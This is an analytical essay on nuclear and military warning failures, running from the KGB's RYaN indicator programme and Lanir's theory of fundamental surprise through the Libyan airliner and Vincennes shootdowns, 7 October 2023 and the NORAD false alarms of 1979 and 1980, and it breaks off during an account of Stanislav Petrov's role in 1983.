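A fuller list, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), survives in the files of the East German secret police, the Stasi. It covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Schaefer and colleagues counted 292 indicators. Some would have been strong evidence, such as crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that were not normally on alert. Others included a full car park at the White House, officials leaving dinners early, former presidents arriving in Washington and the mass slaughter of livestock.

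For some entries in the catalogue, an innocent explanation offered little reassurance. They include troops held at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises" and museums that close, perhaps on the pretext of repairs. Large exercises by America's strategic forces counted as a sign of attack, and so did an end to scheduled exercises at missile training and test sites. Two entries exclude activity related to NATO's large staff exercises, so the KGB knew that exercises could produce misleading signs. But the catalogue has no general rule for telling a real exercise from a pretext.

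A long list of signs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose each of ten signs appears in 90% of the weeks before an attack and in 50% of ordinary weeks. Seeing one of them multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.8. If the signs are independent, seeing all ten multiplies the odds by about 357. But if the ten always appear together, because a single exercise or crisis produces them all, seeing all ten multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

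Schaefer and colleagues identify several RYaN indicators that NATO's exercises in autumn 1983 would have set off together. American aircraft carried 16,000 troops to Europe, participants put on protective suits for simulated chemical attacks, and NATO practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. An officer who ticked each indicator separately would have counted the same exercises several times.

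### A computer score for the danger

The KGB also ran a computer model, which the Board calls VRYAN. Soviet specialists developed it in the mid-1970s, and the KGB put it into service in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, reportedly received the results monthly.

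The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

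Even a perfectly accurate score would not have shown whether American leaders wanted to attack, because the link between Soviet weakness and an American attack was an assumption. Soviet planners supplied figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves, so bad economic results at home could bring the score closer to 40 without any American action. An economist could have corrected any of the 40,000 items without changing that assumption.

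The Board could not tell how much the score influenced the Politburo. It found no sign that the model was part of any military plan. The declassified text does mention a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the opening of the sentence, so its source and certainty are unclear. The Board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, warned that Soviet plans for using computers might never be put into practice.

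### Officers who reported signs they did not believe

According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed a surprise attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

The reports continued anyway. In March 1984 the London office took a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. The office also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

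The KGB had asked whether certain signs were present, so the officers could report them accurately even if they thought the signs had nothing to do with an attack. The cables usually named no source and gave little context, which made it harder for readers in Moscow to think of an innocent explanation. The Board describes a cycle in which leaders' fears led to more reports, and the reports added to their fears.

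London often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow had to remind it. The missed reports may have been a form of resistance, but Moscow could not learn from them what the officers thought was wrong.

Senior officials also had doubts, mainly about the indicators. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed to be more precise and worried about being deceived by false ones. Wolf wrote that officers had to keep assessing whether events really amounted to a crisis. Schaefer and colleagues infer that both men feared a false warning could lead to a pre-emptive Soviet strike. These criticisms were serious, but even with better indicators, officers would still have been looking for signs of a planned attack.

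By early 1985 the KGB had stopped taking the threat of a surprise attack seriously. The Board thought the main reason was probably that no attack had come after more than two years. Some of the leaders most suspicious of the United States had also died or lost their posts. But the monthly RYaN reports continued until April 1989.

### What historians dispute

Good evidence shows that RYaN existed and that Soviet officials discussed a surprise attack. Historians disagree about how frightened the leaders were and how well the system was working in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

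One difficulty is the shortage of Soviet documents. Andrew and Gordievsky reproduced only the first page of the February 1983 instructions in facsimile and printed the rest in English translation. In 2018 the National Security Archive acknowledged that there was little Soviet evidence beyond Gordievsky's material, but it published documents that supported his account of RYaN and showed that concern about war had reached the Politburo and the General Staff. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, found that real fear explained the war scare better than disinformation did. The Board had little doubt that Able Archer worried the Soviet side, but found it hard to gauge how much.

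Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer, and that observers from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, watched the exercise calmly. The East German files give him some support. In August 1984 the KGB and the Stasi were still discussing how to organise the work, and the Stasi began collecting in earnest only in 1985. The full catalogue also dates from 1984, so it cannot show exactly what officers were looking for in November 1983.

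But KGB offices in Western Europe already had their instructions by then. The Board also reports that the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise. An unfinished warning system could still send alarming reports, but that does not show leaders believed them. The surviving documents are stronger evidence of what the KGB assumed than of how close those assumptions came to causing a war.

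### When each side plays a different game

In game theory, a game consists of the players, their options and what each of them wants. The usual analysis assumes that the players know they are in the same game. The operational researcher Peter Bennett dropped this assumption in 1977 when he proposed the hypergame, in which each player acts sensibly in the game they believe they are playing. Their combined choices can lead to a result that none of them expected.

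Suppose NATO plans an exercise. In NATO's game, it can hold the exercise or cancel it, and the Soviet Union has no reason to respond to a harmless drill. In the Soviet game, NATO can also use the exercise as cover for an attack. If raising the alert means a loss of 1 unit for the Soviet side but would prevent a loss of 50 in an attack, it should raise the alert whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 2%. It should therefore do so even if it thinks the exercise is 95% likely to be harmless.

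NATO then sees an alert that makes no sense in its own game. In that game, Soviet leaders know they are safe, so they must be bluffing or preparing an attack. NATO might sensibly move some aircraft to safer bases, but in the Soviet game that looks like another step towards war.

Many entries in the KGB catalogue are defensive measures, such as extra guards, stocked shelters and larger supplies of blood. A country might take these measures because it feared an attack, or because it was about to strike first and expected retaliation. On their own, they therefore do little to distinguish fear from aggression.

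The KGB's search could even have produced some of the signs it was looking for. The catalogue lists closer surveillance of Soviet citizens, new limits on their travel and the expulsion of Soviet staff. A Western government might have done all of these things because it noticed more KGB officers watching its ministries and bases.

American analysts also failed to consider that Soviet leaders might really fear an American first strike. Soviet crews were shortening the time they needed to launch missiles from submarines, and Soviet officials were warning of war both in public and in secret speeches. But two American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The Board warned against mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as we do. American analysts knew that their government was not planning a first strike, and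 could easily assume that Soviet leaders knew it too.

Soviet officers may have made the same mistake in reverse. When they practised defending against NATO, they always imagined it attacking from a large training exercise. Soviet plans for a pre-emptive attack on NATO had long used the same scenario.

During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw evidence of the Soviet alert and did nothing. The Board thought their inaction reduced the danger, but said the officers had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the alert might mean. Raising their own alert would have been a reasonable precaution from their point of view, but the KGB would have treated it as a sign of attack.

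Analysts can use hypergames to show how such a misunderstanding could arise, but they need independent evidence of what each side believed to show that one did. Without that evidence, they can make almost any decision look sensible afterwards by choosing the beliefs behind it. Historians disagree about the evidence for 1983.

### Is warning possible without a causal model?

Without a causal model, these systems could give no warning at all. Heat over Siberia is a warning only to someone who knows that rockets give off heat and may carry warheads. Grabo observes that more facts do not necessarily provide more warning, and Clarkson and colleagues thought that analysts overwhelmed by information badly needed a larger framework for it. RYaN's indicators also led to some real discoveries. Schaefer and colleagues credit the programme with detecting American plans to keep a government running during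 a nuclear war, and they find the full catalogue of indicators more rational than earlier accounts suggested.

But a causal model can include several causes. The Board thought the American estimates should have set out at least three explanations for Soviet behaviour: propaganda, a power struggle in which factions exaggerated the threat, and real fear of an attack. Analysts would have given each a rough probability and estimated the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. The Board accepted that analysts in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely. But wrongly assuming the fear was real would probably not have led the United States to do anything that made war more likely, while wrongly dismissing it might have led the United States to hold a provocative exercise that set off the Soviet warning system.

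Adding explanations can also cause errors. Suppose the officer in the missile example had ten innocent explanations, each as probable as test data and as likely to look like an attack. The probability of an attack would fall to about 1%, and the officer might dismiss a real one. Innocent explanations therefore need evidence too, such as records of how often test data has reached a live screen. The Board accused the analysts of 1984 of explaining away facts that did not fit their conclusion, and analysts with a longer list of explanations could do the same just as easily.

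No list of explanations will be complete. Clarkson and colleagues expected reality to keep surpassing their models and theories. Designers can set aside some probability for "none of these", but they cannot calculate how likely a particular track would be under an explanation that nobody has described. Bayes' rule therefore gives no definite answer, and someone has to judge whether the evidence is strange enough to doubt the listed explanations.

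## Reframing: when the question itself is wrong

Reframing means replacing the question raised by a warning, rather than answering it differently. Suppose a crew has to say whether a track on its screen is an attack or a sensor fault. A crew that decides the sensor is faulty has disputed the alarm, but it reframes the alarm only if it asks what else could put such a track on the screen. It can then consider causes that the designers left out, such as stray test data.

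The idea goes back to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whose book *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) sorts learning into levels. At level zero, a person responds to a signal the same way every time, even after a mistake. At level one, the person corrects mistakes by choosing differently from the same set of alternatives. At level two, the set of alternatives changes, or the person divides up the flow of events differently. At level three, which Bateson thought difficult and rare, the person changes how they form such sets.

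A warning crew at level zero would alert the bombers whenever the screen showed a missile. At level one, it would get better at telling attacks from faults. Reframing belongs to level two, because the crew starts to consider explanations other than an attack or a fault.

Whether an explanation counts as reframing depends on what the system already allows for. An officer who suggests that an alert was caused by a test launch is reframing the question if the report form offers only "attack" and "no attack", but is just answering it if the form includes a box for test launches. A rough test is whether a better measurement of the same thing would settle the matter. A better radar can show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, but not whether its pilot is hostile or lost.

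### Surprise and astonishment

The strategist Zvi Lanir ran a research centre in Israel's foreign ministry in the 1970s. *Experiment Decision Analysis Israel*, which he wrote with Kahneman, describes work he took part in there. In a 1983 study of the Yom Kippur War, he distinguished between situational surprise, an unexpected event that one's picture of the world allows for, and fundamental surprise, an event that shows the picture to be wrong.

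He illustrated the difference with a probably apocryphal story about the dictionary-maker Noah Webster, which Cline (2026), a US Army strategist, retells in *This Is an Every-Service Problem*. Webster came home early and found his wife in another man's arms. She said that he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. She had misjudged only when he would return, while he had been wrong about his marriage.

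Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, set out four differences that Lanir identified.

| | Situational surprise | Fundamental surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Existing beliefs | The event is compatible with them | The event refutes some of them |
| What to watch for | People can define it beforehand | People cannot define it beforehand |
| Information about the future | Can prevent the surprise | Causes the surprise |
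| Learning afterwards | Seems easy | Is difficult |

The third row shows why Lanir thought more data could prevent only situational surprise. Webster's wife could have avoided the scene if she had received a note about his return. A note to Webster about the affair would have astonished him a day earlier, or he would have dismissed it as malicious gossip.

A day's notice can still be useful, even though it doesn't prevent the shock. Webster could have used it to decide what to do, and a government that learns of an attack the day before can move its troops, however badly the news damages its view of the world. Information can therefore reduce the harm from a fundamental surprise if people believe it.

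Additional sensors often provide more detail about what a system already measures. Cline's example is Shijian-21, a Chinese satellite with a robotic arm. China says the satellite is for removing debris from orbit, but the arm could also seize a working satellite. The United States can follow Shijian-21's movements closely, but better tracking would not reveal which use China intends. Cline calls this a fundamental surprise, although American planners who know about both uses can list them as possibilities. It would be a fundamental surprise only to someone who had assumed that a satellite must be either a weapon or a civilian machine.

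Cline also describes what she calls Lanir's paradox, in which improving a system's defences against situational surprise may leave its users more exposed to fundamental surprise. Organisations become efficient by specialising and standardising their work, but this narrows the range of changes they can recognise as important. Her examples include Pearl Harbor, Sputnik and Vietnam, where she says people had the facts but misread them. These examples support the view that good information is not enough, but to show that better systems make people more vulnerable, she would need to compare them with worse systems facing similar dangers.

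### Treating a deep problem as a broken part

Even after a fundamental surprise, people may find an explanation that leaves their beliefs intact. Wears and Webb studied a large American hospital that lost almost all its computer systems for 67 hours. It cancelled 52 major procedures, diverted at least 70 ambulances and spent nearly $4 million.

The trouble began when a network component failed. Engineers replaced it, but the system would not restart, partly because of another hardware fault. They then found that an abandoned project to make the computers more reliable had changed the permissions on the start-up files years before, so nobody in the IT department could correct them.

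A broken component was a situational surprise, because the hospital had had a similar failure 13 years earlier. The changed permissions were a fundamental surprise for the IT staff, who had believed they understood their own system and that only a saboteur could lock them out. They began to ask what else outside contractors had left behind.

Most people at the hospital never asked that question. The full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge. By then, people had decided the cause was a hardware fault, and senior managers found the permissions problem harder to understand. A review after the incident produced 104 lessons, mostly local and technical. The IT managers openly explained what they had found, so Wears and Webb do not blame a cover-up. They also question whether doctors and nurses needed to learn the deeper lesson, since their job was to cope with computer failures, not to prevent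 them.

In *Error Information*, Woods, Dekker and colleagues use the term "fundamental surprise error" for blaming local factors and so not having to change one's beliefs. They cite the label "human error" as an example. The false missile alarm of June 1980 could also be read narrowly, as showing that a chip needed replacing, or broadly, as showing that NORAD could not see what its own messages contained.

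### The Libyan airliner

On 21 February 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan Boeing 727 over the Sinai, then under Israeli occupation, killing 108 of the 113 people on board. Lanir published an analysis of the case in 1989. The people involved could have worked out what had happened without a new sensor, and at least one Israeli thought of the right explanation before the shooting.

MiGFlug's *Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114* (2026), an aviation website's account that draws on the international investigation, describes how the flight from Benghazi to Cairo went off course. The crew expected a 50-knot wind during the descent, but the actual wind was 115 knots. They were using radio beacons far beyond their reliable range, and haze made one stretch of desert look like another. At 12:02 GMT the co-pilot told Cairo that he was ten miles away, when the plane was 105 miles away over the Sinai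 and heading for an Israeli air base.

Israeli radar had detected the aircraft at 11:54, and two Phantom fighters went up to intercept it. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Yiftah Zemer, drew level with the cockpit, about twelve metres away. He lowered his wheels, rocked his wings and signalled the crew to land at the airfield. He tried three times to get the airliner to follow him, then fired tracer rounds across its path. The airliner turned west.

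The people involved had different information and drew different conclusions.

| Who | What they knew | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner's crew | They believed they were near Cairo, and saw fighters beside them | Egyptian fighters were escorting them |
| Cairo air traffic control | They had given an expected flight permission to land, but saw it heading east | Their conclusion is unclear |
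| Zemer | The aircraft had Libyan airline markings, wandered and did not follow his signals | The pilot was lost |
| Israeli commanders | An aircraft had come from Egypt, and its pilot would not land | It might be on a spying mission or an attack |

Commanders had reasons to be suspicious. Israeli forces had raided Palestinian camps in Lebanon early that morning and expected retaliation. According to MiGFlug, they feared that an aircraft might strike Umm Hashiba, a secret warning post in the Sinai, or the nuclear centre at Dimona in southern Israel. *Libyan Airliner May Have Been Spy Plane*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency article relaying an account from the Israeli army's weekly magazine, adds two more reasons. Egyptian anti-aircraft batteries had not fired at the plane, so commanders supposed Egypt knew about its mission, and when the airliner turned west, its course led over Umm Hashiba.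 The article gives the wrong death toll and wrongly says the flight left from Cairo, so it is a better source for what the Israelis thought than for the flight itself.

All of these signs also fitted a lost airliner. The Egyptian batteries had no reason to fire at a flight that Cairo was expecting. A crew that believed it was over Egypt would not land at an unfamiliar military airfield, and would turn west once it realised it had overshot Cairo. The signs seemed to confirm a hostile mission because the only innocent explanation the commanders considered was a pilot who knew where he was.

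The crew's account is contradictory. MiGFlug reports that the co-pilot told his captain there were "four MIGs" behind them, meaning Soviet-built fighters of the kind Egypt flew. But the accident database BAAA reports that the co-pilot, who survived, later said the crew had known that Israeli jets wanted them to land and had refused because of the hostility between Israel and Libya. Even if that is true, the refusal did not show that they were spies, because a civilian crew might also have been afraid to land under Israeli control.

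#### An objection without a reason

Zemer refused at least twice to obey the order to fire. The controller then used a code word for the head of the air force, Major General Mordechai Hod. Hod had obtained the approval of the chief of staff, David Elazar, by telephone. Zemer fired at the base of the right wing, hoping to force a landing on the dunes.

In 2023 the pilot said he had thought, "He's lost", but had not shouted it out. If he remembered correctly after fifty years, his superiors heard him resist an order but didn't hear the explanation that would have changed what they were deciding. They could therefore treat his refusal as reluctance to shoot and overrule it.

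In film from Reuters (1973), Hod said that the pilot had instructions to shoot at the wing tip so that the crew would understand how serious the demand was, and that the captain had ignored this too. Hod seems to have assumed that the crew understood the demand and was refusing, in which case a stronger signal makes sense. It does much less for a crew that does not know whose fighters it is facing or where it is being told to go. The agreed interception signals appeared in the Israeli and Egyptian aviation handbooks and in Air France's crew manual, but MiGFlug notes that they were missing from Libya's handbook.

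The two fears were also urgent for different reasons. A spy plane would escape with its information when it crossed the Suez Canal, whereas a plane sent to crash into a target would stop being a danger once it left. The turn west took the aircraft away from Dimona, although Umm Hashiba still lay on its route. It came down about 20 kilometres from the canal. At the speed BAAA gives for the earlier part of the flight, it would have reached the canal in just over two minutes.

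Checking that people followed procedure may not settle the matter, as the reaction of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, shows. JTA's *ICAO Report Completely Exonerates Israel on Downing of Libyan Plane*, citing a British newspaper, said the investigators had found that the Israeli pilots "complied with the accepted procedures" for warning the airliner. The headline went further than that finding. JTA's *ICAO Governing Council Votes 27-0 to Condemn Israel for Libyan Airliner Tragedy* reports that ICAO's council then decided Israel had "no justification" for the shooting. Both findings can be correct, because Zemer may have made every signal properly to a crew that could not interpret them.

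No automated alarm led to this decision. Radar detected a real aircraft and people supplied the explanation, so the case is not evidence that automation causes anyone to accept the wrong question. People accepted it without a computer, using only a radar track, a procedure and a telephone. An automated system built around the same question could repeat the mistake faster and without Zemer's doubts, although those doubts did not save the airliner in 1973.

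### C3I and boldness

The telephone and radio links mattered more than any computer, because they let a chief of staff decide the fate of an aircraft that he could not see. Lanir also worked on this side of the problem, and in 1988 he published an article with Fischhoff and Johnson about C3I and boldness in war. In a warning system, boldness might mean acting on an explanation that one's superiors have not considered. Four premises suggest that better C3I could make this less common:

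1. A C3I network passes on events in categories that its designers chose beforehand.
2. A better network lets senior commanders follow more events from a distance, so they take over decisions that people at the scene used to make.
3. When an event does not fit the categories, people at the scene are often the first to notice, but acting on what they notice may mean departing from a plan or an order.
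4. People take that risk less readily if they believe that headquarters has a better picture than they do.

If all four are true, an improved network could reduce everyday mistakes but make it harder for a force to respond when its overall understanding of the situation is wrong.

Cline's account of Lanir gives some support to the first premise. Lanir drew on the law of requisite variety, a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. According to this law, a system with too few internal distinctions cannot keep control of surroundings that are more complex than it is. If a controller can pass on only "complying" or "refusing", a crew that has misunderstood will appear as one or the other. Fischhoff and Johnson describe a related weakness in individuals, who tend to overlook obvious options and overestimate how thoroughly they have analysed a problem. A commander looking at a detailed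 display may therefore not notice that an explanation is missing.

The second premise is weaker because it depends on how commanders use the network. The link that carried Hod's order to Zemer could have carried Zemer's explanation back. In June 1980, calls between command posts helped officers reject a false alarm. A network can also give people at the scene information they would otherwise lack, such as news that an airliner is missing.

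Boldness also doesn't indicate who is right. Zemer would have needed boldness to keep refusing, but shooting down an aircraft with airline markings was also bold. Being at the scene doesn't guarantee better judgement either, as the Vincennes case shows.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain had the authority to fire and one of the most advanced air defence systems at sea. The plane had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

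The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. The airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing steadily along a commercial route. Crew members reported a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and later said the aircraft was descending.

Investigators thought the military code had probably come from a military aircraft at the airport, because an operator had left his identification equipment set to that area after the airliner had flown on. They found no fault in Aegis that would explain the reported descent. They thought stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

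Some people treat the case as a warning about relying on complex automated weapons. Others, including Kahn and colleagues, treat it as algorithm aversion, because the crew went against correct data. Neither description fits the whole event, because the crew trusted a reading of the military code that probably came from another aircraft and also misreported a correct altitude reading. People can reject a machine's advice only if they know what it is, and the inquiry's explanation suggests that some of the crew never took in the correct figures.

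It is also a poor example of a missing explanation, because somebody in the ship's control room said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. The crew had the right question, whether the aircraft was civilian or military, but answered it wrongly. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have been strong evidence against an attack. In Bateson's terms, the crew needed to correct a choice at level one.

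The fight with Iranian boats and the earlier warnings still affected how the ship's crew read the evidence, because a contact approaching from an airport that had military aircraft seemed to be part of the same battle. When the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, the ship's crew took its silence as a bad sign, much as Israeli commanders had when the Libyan airliner did not land. But the ship had addressed its radio warnings to an unidentified aircraft, and the airliner's crew may not have realised that the calls were for them.

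A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was also tracking the aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat to his ship, partly because of its course and because his crew had detected no radar signals that an attacking fighter might emit. This single comparison suggests that the battle around the Vincennes mattered as well as the equipment. But the captain of the Sides was in a different position and had less to deal with, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

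### 7 October 2023: trusting the silence

A warning system also influences decisions when no alarm sounds. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel's intelligence services had not produced a warning that put the army on guard.

In *Early Warning Revisited*, Shapira (2025), a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, primarily blames this failure to warn. But he also identifies an underlying failure by intelligence officers and senior commanders to notice that their assumptions about Hamas were out of date, particularly the assumption that Israel was deterring it from a major attack.

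Israel depended heavily on warning. Shapira quotes Ehud Barak, a former head of military intelligence and later prime minister, who wrote in 1985 that normal life in Israel would be inconceivable without it. In a 2019 proposal, Gadi Eizenkot, a former chief of staff, and Gabi Siboni argued that timely warning removed the need for constant readiness. If a government accepts this reasoning, every day without an alarm becomes a reason to keep fewer troops at the border.

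The more attacks a warning system would miss, the less its silence should reassure anyone. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000 before anyone checks the system. If the system would detect 99% of attacks in time, a day without an alarm lowers the chance to about 1 in 100,000. If analysts have misunderstood the enemy and would recognise only half of attacks, it lowers the chance only to about 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher. The screen looks the same in both cases, and because major attacks are rare, years without an alarm or an attack do little to show which kind of system a country has.

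Shapira lists warning, deterrence, defence and the ability to win decisively as the main parts of Israel's security doctrine. In theory, each could make up for a failure in another. But if analysts believe that deterrence is working, they have less reason to interpret preparations as a real plan, and commanders have less reason to strengthen the defences. One mistaken belief can therefore weaken warning, deterrence and defence at once, as in a common-cause failure in a machine.

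An Israeli military inquiry published in February 2025 found that the army had assumed Hamas could invade from about eight points along the border at worst. Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Planners could have improved their surveillance of the eight points and still been unready for an attack on that scale.

Challenging the belief in deterrence would also have meant criticising the commanders' own policy because, as Shapira explains, commanders are responsible for deterrence and intelligence officers for warning. An intelligence officer who reports that the enemy is no longer afraid is telling commanders that part of their strategy has failed. Shapira warns of politicisation, in which intelligence assessments reinforce what commanders already believe about their deterrent. He argues that early warning should identify changes that undermine a country's assumptions, as well as preparations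 for a particular attack, and that commanders should share responsibility for warning.

The 7 October attack may not have been purely a fundamental surprise. A few hours of credible warning would have let Israel move soldiers and civilians, which could have prevented much of the harm, even if its leaders still misunderstood why Hamas was attacking. Shapira proposes using his broader kind of warning alongside the traditional kind.

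### Hindsight and convenient explanations

After a disaster, almost anyone can say that the decision-makers asked the wrong question. Woods and colleagues mention an organisation that noticed a fire at an overseas site and thought it irrelevant. After a fire broke out at its own site, the earlier one seemed critically important. An investigator who starts from the second fire may find it hard to believe that sensible people ignored the first.

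Hindsight can also make people too confident about the next decision. Fischhoff and Johnson point out that people who feel they knew all along what would happen also tend to feel they understand things well in general. A government that blames a disaster on its old assumptions may therefore hold its new ones just as firmly.

The choice of cases adds to the problem, because books and inquiries concentrate on the occasions when the usual explanation was wrong. They give far less attention to the many times it was right, including the hundreds of routine missile detections that American officers handled each year during the Cold War. Cline writes that discomfort is the sign of fundamental surprise, felt when facts fit poorly and familiar responses no longer work. That may be true, but people often feel uneasy about ordinary events too, and nobody has counted how often the feeling was a false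 alarm.

The claim that decision-makers asked the wrong question is more convincing if someone had a better explanation at the time. The KGB officers in London meet this standard because they complained about Operation RYaN while it was under way. Zemer's belief that the pilot was lost is also good evidence, although he described it publicly only in 2023. The remark on the Vincennes about a commercial flight also came before the shooting, but it was a different answer to a question the crew was already asking.

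Another objection is that reframing makes it easy to dismiss a true warning. Almost any sign of an attack could instead be an exercise, a bluff or an attempt to frighten, and an enemy can encourage such explanations. Cline acknowledges that considering more interpretations could cause analytic paralysis and make forces less decisive. She replies that familiar tools are still useful for detecting attacks, but should inform a decision without settling it. This leaves open when a commander should stop considering new explanations and act.

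One way to judge a new explanation is to ask what else should be true if it is correct. If the explanation fits anything an enemy might do equally well, it gives no reason to lower one's guard. The Israelis could not tell from the airliner's turn towards Cairo whether it was lost, because a spy would have fled in the same direction. But a lost crew would probably have been talking to Cairo about its position, and those conversations would have been evidence if the Israelis could have heard them.

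The consequences of being wrong matter as well. If Israeli commanders had accepted that the Libyan pilot was lost and he had been a spy, Israel would have lost some secrets. If he had meant to crash into Umm Hashiba, it would have lost much more, so the commanders could not treat the innocent explanation as free of risk. On 7 October, by contrast, a precautionary deployment would have done far less harm than leaving the border undefended. Looking for an innocent explanation might have saved the airliner, but it would not have protected southern Israel, because the officers responsible already had one in their belief that Hamas did not want a war.

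## Warnings that people did not believe

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to put their units on combat alert. One division obeyed. The other centres recognised the order as a mistake and did nothing, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*.

People have also rejected false alarms of nuclear attack, and they have dismissed true warnings, with thousands of deaths as a result. Both kinds of case are evidence against the claim that people defer to warning systems, though the cases historians know about are not a random sample. But even an alarm that hardly anyone believes can still lead bomber crews to start their engines.

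### Three American alarms

On 5 October 1960 the missile warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which had only just entered service, signalled a massive Soviet attack. According to Borning, the system reported the attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. In Eric Schlosser's account in *Command and Control* (2013), Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, doubted the warning. He asked where Nikita Khrushchev was, and learned that the Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Slemon seems to have needed only a few minutes, and no knowledge of radar, to judge that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack just then. The story comes mainly from later retellings, so its details are less certain than those of the alarms in 1979 and 1980, which led to official inquiries.

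The training data that reached NORAD's live computers on 9 November 1979 were harder to dismiss. They showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the data looked just like an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and that they appeared at all four main command posts. Officers therefore could not call the attack implausible or blame a single faulty screen. Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

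Officers rejected the alarm because the satellites had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts this check six minutes after the alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes, and that eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD was confident there was no attack. The six- and eight-minute timings may refer to different steps, the satellite check and then NORAD's assessment. The officers did not yet know what had caused the alarm when they rejected it. NORAD (1980) describes four months of testing and investigation to find the cause, including a final test in February 1980.

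In June 1980 the faulty chip made the numbers change at random, and every command post rejected them within minutes. Hart and Goldwater report that the response continued anyway. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it set off further preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

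The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the same equipment had already failed for six seconds on 28 May, and that officers had immediately recognised an anomaly. After 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise the error, but the change did not catch it at once when it recurred on 6 June. NORAD was running the computers in their earlier configuration at the time, hoping to reproduce the fault. Even so, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again. Few senior officers are likely to have believed this second alarm, but the standing order to alert the crews still applied.

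### The date of Brzezinski's night call

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said that his military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he heard that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* and Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) link the call to the November 1979 alarm. Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), which he revised after the Archive had published more documents, dates it to 3 June 1980.

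The call that woke Brzezinski more likely came in June than in November 1979. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the June alarm at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The assistant, William Odom, wrote that he monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night and found it "eerie", although this does not show that he woke Brzezinski. The number of missiles also suggests June, since a chip that turns zeros into twos can produce 2,200, whereas the screens in November showed 1,400. But people have probably mixed up their memories of the two alarms. Kimball, for example, attributes the June alarm to simulated attack data, which caused the November one.

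If the call came in June, officers at the command posts had probably stopped believing in the attack by the time it was made. They reached that view within minutes of 2:26, and the whole incident lasted about half an hour. The person preparing to advise the president would then have been more convinced of the attack than the people watching the screens, because he had heard the number of missiles but not the reasons for doubting it.

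### Stanislav Petrov's part in 1983

Podvig's reconstruction gives the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov a smaller part than the popular story does, in which he prevented a nuclear war by disobeying orders. Kimball, for example, follows the popular story and writes that Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, four more. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also had satellite pictures, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Chatham House estimates that the Soviet side had between eight and fifteen minutes for such checks.

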